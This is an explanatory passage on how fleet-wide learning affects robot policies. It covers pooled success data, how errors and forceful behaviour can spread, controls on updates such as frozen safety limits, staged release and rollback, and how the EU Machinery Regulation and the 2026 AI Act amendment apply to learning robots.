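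When one robot fails, the policy learns to copy what other robots did successfully in a similar situation. The researchers tested the policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 trials per task. Average success over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. The two failures in those last 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 6%.

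Some updates made the policy worse. Training with only eight robots lowered success on phone packing and on assembling a stool. With 16 robots, success on phone packing rose to 86.7%, but it fell to 64.2%, 15 points below the starting policy, when the researchers turned off the search for similar situations. It fell to 57.5% when they kept the search but left out the one second of movement before and after each match. Both changes could seem like harmless simplifications, and physical trials were needed to reveal the damage.

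In one working day, 96 robots completed 9,834 trials. The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 robots, including lost network connections and faulty joints, which put robots out of action for 1.3% of their time. Operators monitored the robots' safety, but the main results include no contact forces and no count of collisions, damage or injuries.

The system has one safeguard against dangerous movement. If a robot's control program crashes and restarts, an action computed for the old situation may arrive late and still move the arm. The system therefore tags each action with the identity of the program that requested it, and the restarted program discards any action requested before the crash.

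### How pooling can spread an error

Training robots to copy their successful attempts can make a fleet more forceful even if every success label is correct. In the earlier plug example, half the attempts are gentle and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half are forceful and succeed 80% of the time. Forceful attempts then make up 0.40 / (0.25 + 0.40) ≈ 62% of the successes. If the policy reproduces that mix, 62% of its next attempts will be forceful, and repeating the process raises the share to 72% and then 80%. A shared policy spreads this shift to all the robots, including any whose successes were gentle.

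Wrong labels can spread in the same way. If one operator accepts half-seated plugs as successes, those trials enter the store as examples to copy. They might be only 1% of the data, but if the fleet often fails at insertion, the search will select segments around insertion more often, including the mislabeled ones.

A fleet also encounters rare faults sooner. The 96 robots completed about 1,400 trials an hour. If an update caused damage once in 1,000 trials, a fleet of this size would have its first incident after about 42 minutes on average, while a single robot would take about 67 hours. The team would find out about the fault quickly, but if nobody reacted for eight hours, there would be about 11 incidents.

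### Controls on updates

The best-supported control is to exclude conventional safety components, such as the controller's force cap, from training so that updates don't change how they work.

Learned safety components are harder to keep valid. A failure detector that reads a policy's activations was trained on activations from before the update, so it can become unreliable even if it hasn't changed. The fleet system avoided a similar problem in its search by processing all images with a frozen copy of the original image encoder. A failure detector could probably use a frozen copy in the same way, but it would still need a new alarm threshold because the updated policy may encounter different situations.

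Limiting the size of each change also helps. FIND measures its corrections from the frozen model instead of the previous version, so they can't build up over many updates. With an impedance controller, such a limit also caps the steady force that learning can add. If learning can move the target position by at most 2 millimetres and the stiffness is 5,000 newtons per metre, it can add at most 10 newtons to what the frozen model would have produced from the same position. However, the evidence for such limits, from FIND and the earlier plug experiments, concerns success, and nobody measured whether the limits made contact gentler. FIND's critic learns from the same success labels as the policy, so it would score a harder push higher if it worked more often.

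A regression test repeats a fixed set of tasks with each new version to look for lost skills. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% success on one task takes about 199 trials per version, by the formula for comparing two policies. Eight tasks would take roughly 1,600 trials of the new version, or 21 hours at FIND's pace. A team could run this test once a week, but not after every update to a policy that changes every few minutes, so it makes more sense to train a separate copy and release it occasionally. In the fleet study, trials on two separate robots provided this kind of check for one task at a time and revealed the harmful settings.

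In a staged release, only a few robots get the new version at first. Four robots working at the fleet's pace would complete about 60 trials an hour. If no trial failed, the team would need five hours of trials to conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, and 50 hours to conclude that it was below 0.1%. If something goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version. The fleet study doesn't test staged release or rollback, so the case for them rests on arithmetic like this.

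A rollback also has to cover the data. If recordings made by the faulty version stay in the store, the next round of training will copy them again. Versioned logs make it possible to find those recordings. The fleet system already attaches the policy version to each action it sends and identifies the trial and control program behind each recording.

### When European law requires an outside assessment

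The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Germany's occupational-safety institute, BAuA, says on its page *The new European Machinery Regulation* that there is no transitional period.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess for compliance with the requirements. Two of them involve machine learning. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machines with such systems built in, though only those systems need the independent assessment.

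The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could mean only systems that continue to learn in use, or it could include any trained model, even one whose parameters never change after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broader reading because a trained model's behaviour is hard to foresee whether or not it is still learning. The company sells assessments of this kind, so it would benefit from that reading.

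The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. It also fits the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, in the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). The recitals mention both machines that learn new actions and the risks that arise when a product's behaviour is meant to evolve during its life. But the categories don't specify when the learning has to happen, so the broad reading is also possible. The difference matters for a frozen network that recognises a hand and stops the arm, and for the learned safety filters described earlier. A manufacturer of either should plan for an outside assessment unless official guidance rules it out.

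The European Union defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If a conventional force cap and emergency stop provide all the necessary protection, a learned policy that only does the robot's job, such as inserting plugs, probably falls outside both categories on either reading, even if it learns every night. This changes if the manufacturer relies on the policy for protection, for example to turn a blade away from people. A force cap can't prevent the blade from injuring someone, so the manufacturer has to provide another safeguard or treat the policy as one.

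The Regulation's general requirements apply even without an outside assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning. Freezing safety limits is therefore a legal matter as well as good engineering. A self-evolving control system designed for varying levels of autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The rule on movement space doesn't limit force, so a robot could obey it and still press too hard.

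Manufacturers must also make it possible to log each version of the safety software for five years. That rule doesn't cover a policy with no safety function, but a separate rule requires the machine to record changes to its installed software, which probably includes policy updates.

The European Union requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Learning that the manufacturer sold as a feature is planned, so it wouldn't normally qualify. Under the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen updates and the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The manufacturer can't test policies the robot hasn't learned yet, so that assessment has to rely mainly on limits that hold for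 any policy.

### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have imposed duties directly on high-risk AI in machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from those duties on 27 July 2026. Legislators reasoned that the AI Act might overlap with the Machinery Regulation, and that the machinery sector needed simpler rules suited to its products. Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

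The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Monitoring after sale is especially relevant to robots that keep learning. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Where no harmonised standards exist yet, risk assessments must follow current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

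In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It argues that workers lose directly binding safeguards until the new requirements are in place, that those requirements may be weaker, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as a forklift's AI-supported emergency brake.

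Machinery would have had to wait until 2 August 2028 anyway, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to that date. The forklift brake would still count under the definition that the European Union adopted, because it is meant to prevent collisions. The confederation's concern about weaker requirements is harder to dismiss, because their content depends on what the Commission writes. The requirements will also cover only high-risk AI, which the confederation describes as limited to safety components in products that need an outside assessment. A robot that avoids this assessment because it has a conventional safety system may therefore fall outside the new requirements, however often its policy changes.
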